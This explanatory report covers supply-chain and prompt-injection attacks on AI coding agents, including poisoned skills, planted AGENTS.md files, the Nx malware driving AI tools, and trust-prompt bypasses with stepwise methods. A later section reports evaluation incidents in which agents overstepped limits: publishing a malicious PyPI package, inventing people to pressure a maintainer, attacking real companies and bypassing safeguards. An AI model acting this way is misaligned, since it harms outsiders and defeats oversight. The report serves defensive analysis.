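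Ordinary scanners still work on a plugin's dependencies and scripts. Microsoft documents a check that compares the dependencies with public vulnerability lists and searches the scripts for dangerous patterns. The prose instructions are harder to check, and Red Hat says there is no automated defence against malicious content in an otherwise legitimate skill.

That is too pessimistic for the attacks that Qu and colleagues tested. They ran their skills through SkillScan, a scanner some of them helped develop, and it caught 90.7%. The 99 skills it missed presented their actions as compliance reports, configuration changes or routine deployment steps, and 27 of these also got past a model's own refusals. The test included only malicious skills, so it didn't measure false alarms. The team also hadn't rewritten the skills to evade SkillScan, as a patient attacker would. When Nasr and colleagues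 adapted attacks to each defence they tested, the attacks succeeded far more often.

False alarms are a practical problem. An audit on the marketplace of OpenClaw, the agent that the altered Cline release installed, lists 163 findings for a single plugin. One finding, with a confidence of 87%, concerns comments in which the plugin's author explains that the code reads settings indirectly to avoid false alarms from OpenClaw's scanner. The audit flags this because the workaround also hides the code's behaviour from reviewers, but someone still has to decide whether the author's explanation is honest.

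Qu and colleagues suggest using several models as reviewers, because only about 1.6% of their skills got past all three models in Claude Code. An attacker could practise against all three, but that would take more work than practising against one.

### Permissions and inventories

A skill has no permissions of its own and acts through the agent. Qu and colleagues recommend giving each skill its own permissions. A harness can restrict the agent's tools while a skill is loaded, but it can't trace a command to one text in the context. The restriction therefore has to cover everything the agent does during that time, including work unrelated to the skill.

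Lists of approved commands have also had conventional bugs. In versions of Cursor before 2.3, commands built into the shell could run even if the user's list was empty. An update can fix that, but Liu and colleagues found a way around the list itself. They told Cursor to write the planted commands into the project's main program file, and in 277 of 314 tests the file contained the malicious code. A developer who had refused to let the agent run commands could then have run them herself by starting the program.

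Sandboxes have a similar limit. Codex's sandbox let the agent write files inside the project because that is part of its job, so the agent could create settings files there that directed Python's installer to another package index. In *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector*, Trent (2026) advises developers to treat the agent as untrusted code that an attacker may be steering. In this case, developers would also have to review the files the agent leaves behind before using them outside the sandbox.

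A software bill of materials could list a plugin by its source and commit hash. When someone took over one of AIR's 925 skills, a company with such a list could quickly find out whether it was affected. The list would also need to include the packages each skill uses, since many skills depend on versions with known CVEs. Rule files are harder to track because people copy them into their projects and edit them. A search for the original's hash would miss every edited copy, just as it would have missed the Japanese translation of the `react-codeshift` skill. The list also wouldn't show which combinations of agent and model will act on a badly worded instruction.

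### Security rules written as a skill

Some defences, like the attacks, are written in prose. SkillShield, by Wu and colleagues, produces a security policy from known attacks and places it in the agent's standing instructions. It includes the whole policy from the start of the session, because a hostile request might otherwise influence the model before it has read the rules.

The team tested six language models on RedCode, a collection of harmful requests for coding agents. The agents carried out 67.4% of the harmful actions without a defence and 43.6% with one general policy. A separate filter model, Llama Guard 3, gave about the same result as the general policy. A policy written for a single type of attack reduced the figure to 14.5%, but its user has to know in advance which type to expect. Space in the standing instructions is limited, so a policy that covers more attacks has less room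 for each. The general policy did better against requests to write malware, reducing the average severity score from 3.37 to 0.58 on a ten-point scale.

With SkillShield, agents refused an average of 0.14% of 731 legitimate programming tasks for safety reasons, although the team didn't measure whether they completed the others. Protection against harmful actions weakened when an attacker presented the request as part of a fictional role.

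These tests used harmful requests, and Wu and colleagues make no claim about instructions hidden in project files. The closest evidence for poisoned skills comes from OpenHands. After Qu and colleagues reported their attack, the OpenHands developers added a warning that text from a repository is untrusted, and three attacks that had worked before then ended in refusals. Three cases are too few to estimate how often the warning works. The warning also works only if the model gives it more weight than the skill, and an attacker can keep rewriting the skill until the model follows it instead.

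## NVIDIA, OpenAI and what a hijacked agent adds to a malicious library

A developer who installs a skill chooses to give her agent someone else's instructions. A malicious library can give the agent instructions without her choosing to, by writing an instruction file into her project when the library runs. NVIDIA's security testers demonstrated this attack on Codex in 2025, and OpenAI replied that it added little to the risk of a compromised dependency. Vendors responded similarly to later reports about hostile repositories. In those cases the user had accepted a *trust prompt*, the dialog in which a coding agent or editor asks whether she trusts a project folder.

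### The library that wrote an AGENTS.md file

NVIDIA's team wrote a small Go program that prints "Hello, World!" and gave it one dependency, a malicious library of their own. They then asked Codex to change the greeting to "Hello OpenAI". Codex ran in a fresh, isolated environment, and the team had switched off its internet access.

1. Codex builds the project, and the library's code runs.
2. The library checks for an environment variable that Codex sets. If the variable is missing, the library does its normal job, so a developer who tries it on her own machine notices nothing.
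3. If the variable is there, the library writes an AGENTS.md file into the project, replacing any that exists.
4. Codex finds the file and treats it as the project's guidance. The file tells it to add a five-minute pause to the start of the program and to describe the change as the one the developer asked for.
5. Codex adds the pause, along with a comment asking any AI tool that summarises the pull request to leave it out. The summary leaves it out.

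Blocking install scripts, as npm now does, would not stop this attack, because the library writes the file when the program calls one of its ordinary functions.

The developer could have caught the change by reading the code. The planted file also contained an instruction to ignore her request, so the finished program in NVIDIA's post still prints "Hello, World!", with the pause and the odd comment just above that line. NVIDIA showed that someone who relies on the summary can miss such a change, but gave no success rate. AI code editors followed many of the poisoned rule files in the AIShellJack tests, so NVIDIA's result is unlikely to be a fluke.

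### What the library could have done alone

NVIDIA reported the attack on 1 July 2025. On 24 July, OpenAI asked how much risk the attack added beyond that of an ordinary compromised dependency, and whether the developer would see the change in the diff. NVIDIA replied that an attack that uses an AI agent can adapt, and that people checking diffs by hand miss things. OpenAI closed the matter on 19 August.

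OpenAI's case is strong for the attack as NVIDIA built it. The library is part of the program, so a library author who wants the program to pause for five minutes can put the pause in the library's own function, where it won't appear in any pull request. The author could also have the library edit the project's source directly. Going through Codex gives the attack more ways to fail and leaves a suspicious comment behind.

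Hijacking the agent helps a malicious library only if the agent can do something the library can't. Suppose the owner of the online shop runs Codex on her own computer. Its sandbox confines shell commands but not MCP servers, and she has connected one that can change customers' orders. A malicious library that runs during a test is confined to the sandbox, but it can write an instruction file there, and the agent may follow it and change the orders. This is a confused deputy, and OpenAI's argument doesn't cover it, because the library couldn't have reached the orders by itself.

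NVIDIA's own test contains a milder example. With internet access off, the library had no obvious way to send anything out of the environment, but Codex's pull request was supposed to go outside it. NVIDIA suggests that attackers might use the pull request to run code in the checks GitHub runs on pull requests. On a computer with no sandbox, the library already has all the user's rights, and the agent adds few or none. So the more tightly a developer confines her dependencies, the more useful an agent with wider rights becomes to an attacker.

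A planted instruction file can also keep steering agents after the developer has removed the library, if someone saves the file with the project. Daniel Vaughan's *Indirect AGENTS.md Injection* (2026) explains that Codex loads its instruction file, AGENTS.md, before it starts work and keeps it for the whole session. Attackers have already used agents' settings to persist in this way. Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) mentions three malicious npm packages that installed *hooks* in Claude Code, which are commands that the harness runs at set moments, so that their code ran whenever the developer reopened the project. A hook runs without a model reading it, though, and LiteLLM's attackers got much the same effect from a file that Python processes at startup, so the agent's settings are one more place to check when cleaning up after an attack.

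The strongest point in NVIDIA's favor is that Codex put the pause in the project's own source, which SBOMs don't list and dependency scanners don't check. If the pause were in the library, an advisory could identify the bad version, and removing that version would remove the pause. A library can also edit the source itself, but its author has to prepare an edit that suits projects he has never seen. An agent can adapt the edit to each project and then write a plausible description of it.

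NVIDIA demonstrated the agent's description of its change but hardly tested its ability to adapt the change to a project, since a few lines of ordinary code can add a pause to a Go program. A harder test would have the agent plant a subtle flaw, such as a missing check on file names, in several unfamiliar projects, and would count how many reviewers notice.

NVIDIA recommends pinning dependencies, restricting which programs may change AGENTS.md, and setting alerts for unexpected changes to files. A harness could also ignore any AGENTS.md that differs from the last committed version. These measures protect the file, but the malicious library could print the same instructions in an error message, which the agent also reads. The agent would give the instructions less weight there than in an instruction file.

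eSecurity Planet's *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* reports that OpenAI has since hardened its repository workflows and documented AGENTS.md as untrusted input. OpenAI was responding to research presented at the Black Hat conference in 2026, in which a writable AGENTS.md again allowed a lasting prompt injection.

### What AI tools added to the Nx malware

A week after OpenAI closed NVIDIA's report, attackers published infected versions of Nx, using the npm token they had stolen through a pull request title. Kurmi (2025), of StepSecurity, says the first appeared at 10:32 p.m. UTC on 26 August and that they stayed up for just over five hours. The attack shows what an agent added when a real attacker could already run code.

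The malware's ordinary code collected environment variables and tokens for GitHub and npm, then posted them in a public repository it created under the victim's GitHub account. The malware also checked for the command-line versions of Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q. If it found one, it started the tool with approval questions switched off and gave it a prompt to search the disk and list files worth stealing.

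The malware started the tool and supplied the prompt, as the computer's owner could have done, so nobody had to trick an agent in the middle of a developer's session. In Okta's *The s1ngularity attack*, the researcher McCarty describes this as a development of "living off the land", the practice of using trusted programs already on a victim's machine.

*s1ngularity's Aftermath*, by the cloud security company Wiz, found that the AI part of the attack stole data in fewer than a quarter of cases. About half of the victims had at least one of the three tools, but many of those tools were not set up properly or had run out of credit. Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests. Gemini's default limits on which folders it may read stopped almost a quarter of its searches. In many other cases the tool searched only Nx's own folder and returned 14 or 15 harmless files.

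GitGuardian's *The Nx s1ngularity Attack* (2025) reports a similar failure rate. Only 33% of the systems in its sample had such a tool. The malware tried to use one on 366 systems, and 95 of them produced the list of files. The attackers rewrote the prompt twice during the attack. In one version they claimed to be conducting an authorised penetration test, and Wiz links this wording to more refusals.

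The stolen files contained little of value. Wiz found fewer than 100 distinct working secrets in more than 20,000 files, whereas the whole attack leaked over 2,000. The ordinary code also enabled the worst of the later damage. On 28 August the attackers used stolen GitHub tokens to make victims' private repositories public. Wiz counted more than 6,700 of these repositories, while GitGuardian counted 10,767 and found 11,168 working secrets in them.

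Wiz's *The emerging use of malware invoking AI* argues that the attackers would have done better without the AI tools. They could have used a model to write the search code on their own machines, tested it, and put the finished code in the package. A prompt might be harder for security software to detect than familiar malicious code, or the software might allow it because a trusted AI tool runs it. But Wiz's author suspects the attackers mostly wanted to try something new.

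Kurmi calls the Nx compromise the first documented case of malware using AI command-line tools to look for data, and Socket's *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools* calls the technique novel. A month earlier, an attacker had tried something similar by adding a prompt to Amazon Q's extension for VS Code that told the agent to delete the user's files and cloud resources. The attacker got the command wrong, and AWS says the prompt did not run successfully in customers' environments.

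The Nx attack supports OpenAI's view on theft. The agents had the same permissions as the malware that started them, so they couldn't reach anything the malware couldn't, and they searched badly. A more capable agent would probably search better, or it might refuse more often. NVIDIA's case is strongest for hidden changes to source code, and the attackers didn't ask the agents to make any.

### Pressing Enter at the trust prompt

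In NVIDIA's scenario and in the Nx attack, the victim's project used a malicious package. An attacker can also publish a whole project and persuade a developer to open it. Adversa AI's *TrustFall*, published on 7 May 2026, shows what can happen next in Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor CLI and Copilot CLI.

The attack on Claude Code needs two small settings files in the project. One gives the command that starts an MCP server, and the other makes Claude Code approve that server. When the developer opens the folder and presses Enter at the trust prompt, Claude Code runs the command with all her permissions and no sandbox, before the model has read anything. The command can contain the code that fetches the rest of the attack, so the project doesn't need a suspicious script.

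The four tools behave the same way but word their prompts differently.

| Tool | Does the trust prompt mention MCP servers? | Does it list them? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No | No |
| Gemini CLI | Yes | Yes |
| Cursor CLI | Yes | No |
| Copilot CLI | No | No |

All four preselect "yes". Before version 2.1, Claude Code warned that the project's MCP file could run code, and it let the user trust the folder with MCP servers disabled. The newer prompt reads, "Is this a project you created or one you trust?"

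Anthropic declined the report. In its view, a user who trusts the folder consents to the project's whole configuration and to whatever runs afterwards. Adversa AI accepts that Anthropic may draw the line there, but doubts that users know what they are agreeing to. The current prompt says that Claude Code can "read, edit, and execute files here". A careful reader would expect some code to run, but "here" suggests the project folder, while an MCP server can also read the user's SSH keys and every other project on the machine.

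Adversa AI also points out that Claude Code's warnings are inconsistent. If a project tries to switch off Claude Code's approval questions, the user gets a separate red warning with "No, exit" preselected. A project that approves its own MCP servers triggers no such warning, even though the servers start without any decision by the model. Anthropic replied that the two settings apply to different parts of the product and that the red warning is an extra precaution.

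A longer prompt might not help much. The attacker chooses the server's name, and "linter" looks harmless in a list. Datadog Security Labs also found a way to run code in Claude Code without an MCP server. A project's settings can change the folders where the computer looks for programs. Claude Code runs Git when it starts, so the researchers put their own program called `git` in the project, and Claude Code ran that instead. A prompt that listed every setting that could let a project run code would be long, and most people would skip it.

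User consent is a poor defence on a build server, because nobody sees a prompt. Anthropic's official GitHub workflow runs Claude Code without a terminal and enables a project's MCP servers automatically. According to Adversa AI, an outsider's pull request can therefore start a server and read any credentials the workflow holds. Google changed Gemini CLI's rules for unattended use after the Black Hat research, in which a flaw in the tool received the maximum severity score of 10.

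Companies can protect themselves against TrustFall without a new prompt. Claude Code accepts centrally managed settings that projects cannot override, and administrators can use them to stop projects from approving their own servers. Alex Polyakov, Adversa AI's chief technology officer, says in Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* that he has rarely seen companies do this.

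### Trust that never expires

Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* describes an attack on a project that was harmless when the developer accepted the prompt. Months later, someone with a stolen GitHub token changes the command that starts one of the project's MCP servers. The developer downloads the change with `git pull` and opens her agent, which runs the new command without asking again. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw, because the program keeps relying on a check after the thing it checked has changed.

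Mindgard, an AI security company, reported this behaviour in Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI in February 2026. All three vendors closed the reports. Anthropic said that trusting a project includes trusting its future contents, and that teams should catch bad changes in code review. OpenAI added that repeated questions would lead people to approve without reading, especially if several tools asked about the same change. Google said the behaviour was intended.

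Mindgard replies that there is nothing in the prompt about future commits or colleagues who may not have joined the project yet. A reviewer can easily miss a one-word change to a settings file in a pull request that touches forty files. Mindgard expects few extra questions, because teams seldom change these settings once a project is running.

The vendors have a better argument than approval fatigue, which is that developers already run new code from their colleagues whenever they pull changes and run the tests. Neither Git nor the test program prompts them to confirm that they still trust the folder. An attacker who can change the MCP settings can usually change a test as well. Changing the settings gives him an extra advantage only if the developer opens the agent before running anything, or if reviewers read settings less carefully than code.

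Mindgard's remedy is easy to implement, though. The agent would store a hash of the relevant settings when the user approves them. If the hash changed, it would ask her again and show her what changed and who changed it. This applies pinning to the user's approval. VS Code already asks again when someone changes an MCP server's settings, according to Microsoft's documentation. Mindgard says Codex computes such a hash but doesn't use it to revoke earlier approvals.

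OpenAI has adopted part of the idea. Datadog Security Labs found that by August 2026, Codex hashed each hook and skipped it until the user had reviewed that exact version. The hash covers the hook's definition but not any script the hook calls, so an attacker can change the script without changing the hash. Codex also still started a trusted project's MCP servers without asking the user again.

### Editors and build scripts

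Attacks like these predate AI coding tools. Microsoft has described a campaign called Contagious Interview, in which fake recruiters asked developers to download a project and trust it in VS Code. The editor then ran a task defined in the project, with no coding agent involved. Datadog Security Labs uses the campaign as its example of how attackers get people past a trust prompt.

Developers have also run strangers' build scripts for decades. The usual precaution, as Help Net Security puts it, is to look at what's inside before running it. A developer can download a project and read its build script before running it, but a tool that runs project code as soon as she opens the folder doesn't give her that chance. Editors ran code this way before coding agents existed, which is why they have trust prompts.

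Coding agents probably make the problem worse, because people also use them to find out what unfamiliar code does. AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* notes that Anthropic suggests using Claude Code to scan open-source libraries for vulnerabilities. Someone who opens a suspicious project in an agent to inspect it has to answer the trust prompt before she can learn whether to trust the project. If she declines, Mindgard says, the agent typically becomes read-only or doesn't work as expected. Datadog Security Labs advises developers to treat trusting a project the same as running its setup script.

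Some flaws in these prompts had also appeared in editors. Claude Code once ran `git status` before showing its trust prompt, and Git settings stored in a project folder can name a program for Git to run. Nizry points out in *Arbitrary code execution and Claude Code CLI* that the same command had let attackers bypass the prompt in VS Code in 2021 and in JetBrains' editors in 2022. Anthropic stopped running that command before the prompt, but a later version still ran five other Git commands before it, and Nizry found a way to exploit one of them. Anthropic had fixed this as well by 16 December 2025.

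### Which flaws received a CVE

Vendors declined TrustFall and Mindgard's report, but they have accepted and fixed similar-looking flaws, often with a CVE. Their decision usually depended on whether the user had approved the action, as the vendor defines approval.

| Case | What happened | The user's approval |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-59536, Claude Code | A project's MCP server started | She had not yet answered the trust prompt |
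| CVE-2026-33068, Claude Code | A project's settings file suppressed the trust prompt | She never saw the prompt |
| Flaw fixed in Claude Code 2.1.84 | A project passed itself off as a folder she had trusted before | She never saw the prompt |
| CVE-2025-55284, Claude Code | Hostile text led the agent to send out secrets | The commands ran without asking her |
| CVE-2025-54136, Cursor | An MCP server's command changed | She had approved the old command |
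| TrustFall, declined | A project's MCP server started | She had accepted the trust prompt |
| Mindgard's report, declined | An MCP server's command changed | She had accepted the trust prompt earlier |

The first case and TrustFall involve the same kind of server, which could do the same damage. In October 2025 Anthropic fixed the first by making the server wait for the user's answer. MITRE's *Claude Code has a Workspace Trust Dialog Bypass via Repo-Controlled Settings File* (2026) classifies CVE-2026-33068 as reliance on untrusted input in a security decision, which fits because a stranger's file could switch off the prompt. According to GitLab's advisory, the file could put the user into a permissive mode without her consent. According to Rapid7, an attacker exploiting the flaw in the third row had to guess the path of a folder the victim already trusted.

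A prompt injection flaw can receive a CVE, as one in Claude Code did with CVE-2025-55284. *Claude Code*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, describes how hostile text could lead the agent to leak API keys by putting them in requests to look up web addresses. Claude Code ran the necessary commands without asking the user, and Anthropic fixed this in June 2025. As with the Copilot flaw, a new release could correct which actions the harness allowed without approval.

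Cursor's case fits the rule less neatly. Its flaw closely resembles the one Mindgard reported, but Cursor fixed it within 13 days. Cursor's users approved each server by name, so a changed command under an old name clearly exceeded what they had agreed to. The other three vendors ask users about the folder as a whole and say that approval covers later changes, so behaviour that is a vulnerability in Cursor can be a feature in their products.

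Adversa AI thinks this way of deciding hides a larger mistake. It counts three patches to Claude Code in six months, each for a single dangerous setting that a project could supply. One of those settings redirected the agent's traffic to an attacker. Adversa AI would bar projects from supplying any setting that lets more code run. This would be an ordinary design change, like npm's decision to block install scripts by default.

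A CVE is therefore a poor guide to whether a risk is new or how serious it is. The malicious Nx releases were deliberate malware, yet they have a CVE, recorded in GitLab's *CVE-2025-10894* (2025). Vendors act quickly when a flaw is clearly in their own code. BeyondTrust's *How Command Injection Vulnerability in OpenAI Codex Leads to GitHub Token Compromise* describes a flaw that BeyondTrust reported to OpenAI on 16 December 2025, and OpenAI released a first fix seven days later. To fix the problem NVIDIA reported, OpenAI would have had to change which files Codex treats as instructions.

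### Would a careful person have done the same?

A demonstration from June 2026 involved no special settings files, only setup steps of a kind developers follow every week. Hall and Engelbrecht (2026), in *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*, describe how they did it for 0DIN, Mozilla's programme for finding flaws in AI systems. Help Net Security's *Mozilla warns of indirect prompt injection risk in AI coding agents* sets out the steps:

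1. The project's README gives normal-looking setup instructions, which Claude Code follows.
2. A Python package fails the first time it runs. Its error message says to run an initialisation command.
3. Claude Code runs the command, which starts a shell script.
4. The script looks up a text record attached to an internet domain, which the attacker controls, and runs whatever the record contains.
5. The record opens a connection through which the attacker can type commands on the developer's computer.

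The harmful code isn't in the project, so scanning the project won't reveal it, and the attacker can change it at any time. SecurityWeek quotes the researchers as saying it was "three indirection steps away from anything Claude Code actually evaluated".

Many people would have done what Claude Code did. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding agents can be tricked into installing malware* stresses that each step looks ordinary, including the text record, a type that email systems use routinely. When a tool fails and shows the command that will fix it, most developers run the command, much as Eriksen would have approved MikroORM's unregistered package.

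A careful person might have opened the shell script. She couldn't have seen the attacker's code, but she would have seen that the script runs text from the internet without checking it, which is reason enough to stop. The researchers didn't give the project to human developers, so the demonstration can't show whether people would have done better.

Whether Mozilla's demonstration was a prompt injection is also debatable. The project's text did not divert Claude Code from setting up the project, since running the initialisation command was part of the setup. The attack would work on a person for the same reason, whereas NVIDIA's depended on a program that follows instructions in AGENTS.md. This makes Mozilla's attack closer to the old risk of running a stranger's build script.

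The agent does change what the developer knows after an attack. A developer who types the commands herself can remember them when she learns that her passwords were stolen. In the demonstration, the developer got no notice that the attacker's code had run.

0DIN wants agents to show what a command will execute as well as its text. This would help with the shell script, but the text record can change after the agent shows it and before the script reads it, unless the agent saves a copy and runs that. Datadog Security Labs recommends opening unfamiliar projects in a disposable environment that holds no passwords or keys. The attacker would still get his connection but would find little there to steal, whether a person or an agent had followed his instructions.

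## AI agents that attacked the software supply chain unasked

In the summer of 2026, AI agents taking security tests attacked outsiders' real systems to finish the tests. One published a malicious package on PyPI, and another tried to get harmful code into an open-source project. No outsider's text had steered these agents, whereas an issue title had steered Claude at Cline, and researchers had prepared every step that led Claude Code to the harmful code in Mozilla's demonstration.

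### The package that Claude Mythos 5 published

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes how three of its models broke into the systems of three organisations. The models were doing *capture-the-flag* exercises, in which the player breaks into a machine to retrieve a piece of secret text, built by an outside company, Irregular. The prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. The prompt didn't limit where Claude could look for the secret. The models had their usual safety training but ran without the classifiers that normally block hacking, because Anthropic wanted to measure what the models could do.

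Claude Mythos 5 found a document with instructions for a fictional company's new developers to install a Python package that didn't exist. Anyone could register the missing name, as had been the case with `react-codeshift`, and Mythos 5 published a malicious package under it on the real PyPI. Fifteen systems ran the package in the roughly one hour before PyPI's security systems removed it. One of them, a security company's malware scanner, leaked credentials, which Mythos 5 used to get into that company's database.

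In a longer, later assessment, Anthropic says it believes all 15 systems belonged to security companies that install new packages to inspect them. If so, no developer included this package in a program. A three-day cooldown would also have kept it out. The company that was harmed had left working credentials where the code it was inspecting could access them. LiteLLM had made a similar mistake by running its scanner in the same environment as its publishing credentials.

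The other two break-ins did not involve the supply chain. In four runs of one exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target. It downloaded user records and, in at least one run, deleted an account. An internal research model broke into other people's systems after its own target had shut down, but stopped when it recognised a real company. By 30 July, Anthropic had managed to contact two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

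### Anthropic's second assessment

Anthropic at first called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning that the faulty setup was more to blame than the model's conduct. Claude had been wrongly told it was offline, so it treated real systems as part of the exercise. In the later assessment, Anthropic says it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said about them.

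Its researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results of each action in the PyPI run, one at a time. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system, while Mythos 5 had clearly described only about 1% that way during the run. At one point it wrote that uploading to the real PyPI would be a supply-chain attack and would not be okay, but then said it was fairly confident the internet was simulated.

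The researchers also replayed the run from just before Mythos 5 committed to the upload, adding signs that the internet was real. Mythos 5 mentioned that the internet might be real in about 88% of these replays, up from 11%, but went ahead with the upload about as often. It gave up the upload only when the output included an explicit statement that the machine was live on the public internet. Even then, in 22% of the replays it looked for a simulated place to upload the package instead.

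Anthropic calls these faults biased reasoning and recklessness. It found no sign that any of the models had a goal beyond the assigned exercise. The internal model's decision to stop is less reassuring given that, when the researchers replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

The second review found a fourth incident, from January. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally cut off its own target and tried to abandon the exercise, but the command for giving up didn't work. It tried seven more times. In the same run, it broke into a stranger's machine. In replays where researchers gave the internal research model a working way to give up, it always did so within four turns of losing its target. Anyone who runs agents on long tasks could easily provide such an exit.

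### The maintainer who refused the code

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found a similar problem in its own tests on 28 July, when its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. AISI's incident report covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to break into simulated company networks. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' classifiers.

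In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the test. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (about one in five), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. The runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages with accounts and instructions that later agents found and used.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. The agent also sent harmful files directly to people and attempted prompt injection by leaving hidden instructions for other AI coding tools to find. A member of the public who suspected the code opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on people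 being vigilant. According to Scientific American, AISI called this the clearest example it had seen of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions.

AISI accepts part of the blame. Errors in some prompts made the exercise look impossible to solve by permitted means, and AISI had not specifically told the agents to leave outsiders alone. But OpenAI says the prompt listed the networks the agents were allowed to attack and named several systems they were not. Some agents also went outside the exercise even though they had everything they needed to solve it properly.

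### GPT-6 Astra in simulation

In September, AISI reported its tests of a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, run entirely in simulation and again with the classifiers off. AISI gave the model a security exercise and a summary of earlier failed attempts (Punto Informatico, *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*). Astra completed an attack on simulated open-source software outside the exercise in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs and the older GPT-5.5 in none (Help Net Security, *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to*, 2026). AISI then rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, but Astra still occasionally completed an attack.

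Astra often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. An automatic reply told it to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic.

OpenAI's own tests rank the models in the opposite order. According to its launch announcement, quoted in Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. Both results can be correct for their own tests, so a good score on one test is weak evidence of how a model will do on another. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

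AISI considers the main limitation to be that Astra may have detected that it was in a simulation and behaved differently as a result. Its behavior there may therefore not show what it would do on real systems. But Mythos 5 repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation, so a model that attacks only when it classifies its environment as simulated could still attack real systems by mistake.

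### How much this says about everyday coding

Anthropic thinks the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use because people who want a failing test fixed don't ask a coding agent to break into a company, and AISI sees no clear sign of it outside testing. The testers had also switched off classifiers that would have helped. Anthropic found that the classifiers it ships with a later model, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked its three main incidents, and that those in Claude Code's automatic mode would have blocked two of them. A different monitor, which reads the model's reasoning after the event, missed the PyPI case because it classified the environment as simulated based on Mythos 5's reasoning.

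In ordinary coding, as in these tests, an agent can get stuck. A build may fail, or a password may be missing, and the agent looks for another way to finish. The closest evidence is OpenAI's simulation of 54,218 internal tasks for its coding agent, Codex, which Gooding also reports. Astra received 34 flags for more serious misbehaviour, about one for every 1,600 tasks, and Sol received 73. In one case, Astra used a service's credential to read Slack messages. In another, it changed a deployment script to get around a safeguard. These figures come from the model's developer and count only what its monitoring flagged. Still, they suggest that in everyday work the problem is an agent sidestepping its own company's rules, and that this is rare per task, though a large company may run thousands of tasks a day.

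Clear limits reduced the behaviour in several experiments. The Astra figures in this table come from an earlier AISI test than the one that produced the 29.2% result.

| Experiment | Went ahead without clear limits | Went ahead with clear limits |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, replayed near harmful steps | 100% | 10% immediately after a reminder of the scope, 60% three turns after it |
| Opus 4.7, replayed at the real company's site | 69% | 23% after a notice on the site forbidding access, 0% after a note from the operator |
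| Astra, simulated exercise | 12% (60 of 499) | 0.4% (2 of 500) when AISI forbade internet use |

The Mythos 5 result is the most worrying for coding agents, because one request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. A rule the user states once at the start may have lost much of its effect by the time the agent needs to follow it. A harness could repeat the rule before risky actions, though a permission check outside the model would be more reliable.

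In a simulated version of the PyPI exercise, the newer models Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took a severely harmful action about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

### Worms, compiler bugs and contractors

A worm such as Shai-Hulud also spreads from one victim to the next without further orders. But its author intended this and wrote the steps in advance, so a defender who captures a copy can learn what it will do elsewhere. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular wanted a malicious package on PyPI, and nobody had written the steps that put it there. The runs were somewhat predictable, since Opus 4.7 picked the same wrong company four times, but an engineer could learn this only by running the exercise again.

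As with a compiler bug, nobody intends the harm these agents do. But a faulty compiler only produces the wrong instructions, and if something blocks the result, it doesn't try another way to produce it. Mythos 5 spent most of its session getting past obstacles to the upload, in pursuit of a goal that came from the exercise. *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier, 2026) calls such conduct "genie behavior", which suggests a wish granted in a way that the person who made it never wanted.

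This makes a human contractor a better comparison. Companies hire contractors to break into their systems, and a careful contract lists which systems they may touch. A contractor who can't get into those might be tempted to try the client's supplier. AISI's report warns about agents with privileged access that act beyond their authorised scope, a warning that could also apply to an untrustworthy employee. Chris Hughes of Zenity had made a similar point after the Cline attack, calling agents "privileged actors". The comparison fits the Codex cases especially well, because staff also borrow credentials and bypass safeguards to get their work done. Companies already have ways to deal with this, such as narrow permissions, logs, and a second person's approval for releases.

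The experiments partly support the comparison. Opus 4.7 mostly held back when a notice said it had no permission, and Astra asked before acting. But a contractor who is told that a system is off limits doesn't usually forget three steps later, and she knows that she could lose her job or go to prison. Anthropic itself says that a human participant who went to the same lengths as Mythos 5 would probably have realized that this was no longer an exercise. A company can also dismiss a reckless contractor, but stopping a reckless agent in one session doesn't stop the same model from working in what may be thousands of others.

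### Whether isolation would have been enough

The simplest reply is that the testers failed to isolate their agents. Anthropic says its incidents would not have happened if the environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. Willison was surprised that AISI used no network sandboxing, and found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given the open network and the disabled classifiers. AISI mostly advises organisations to follow "standard cyber hygiene", including caution with code from outsiders.

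This explains why the agents could do harm, and the fix is conventional. A company can let an agent download packages from PyPI through a proxy that refuses uploads and blocks other sites. This suits everyday coding, where an agent seldom needs to publish packages. With such a proxy in place, Mythos 5 could not have published its package, whatever it had concluded about the internet.

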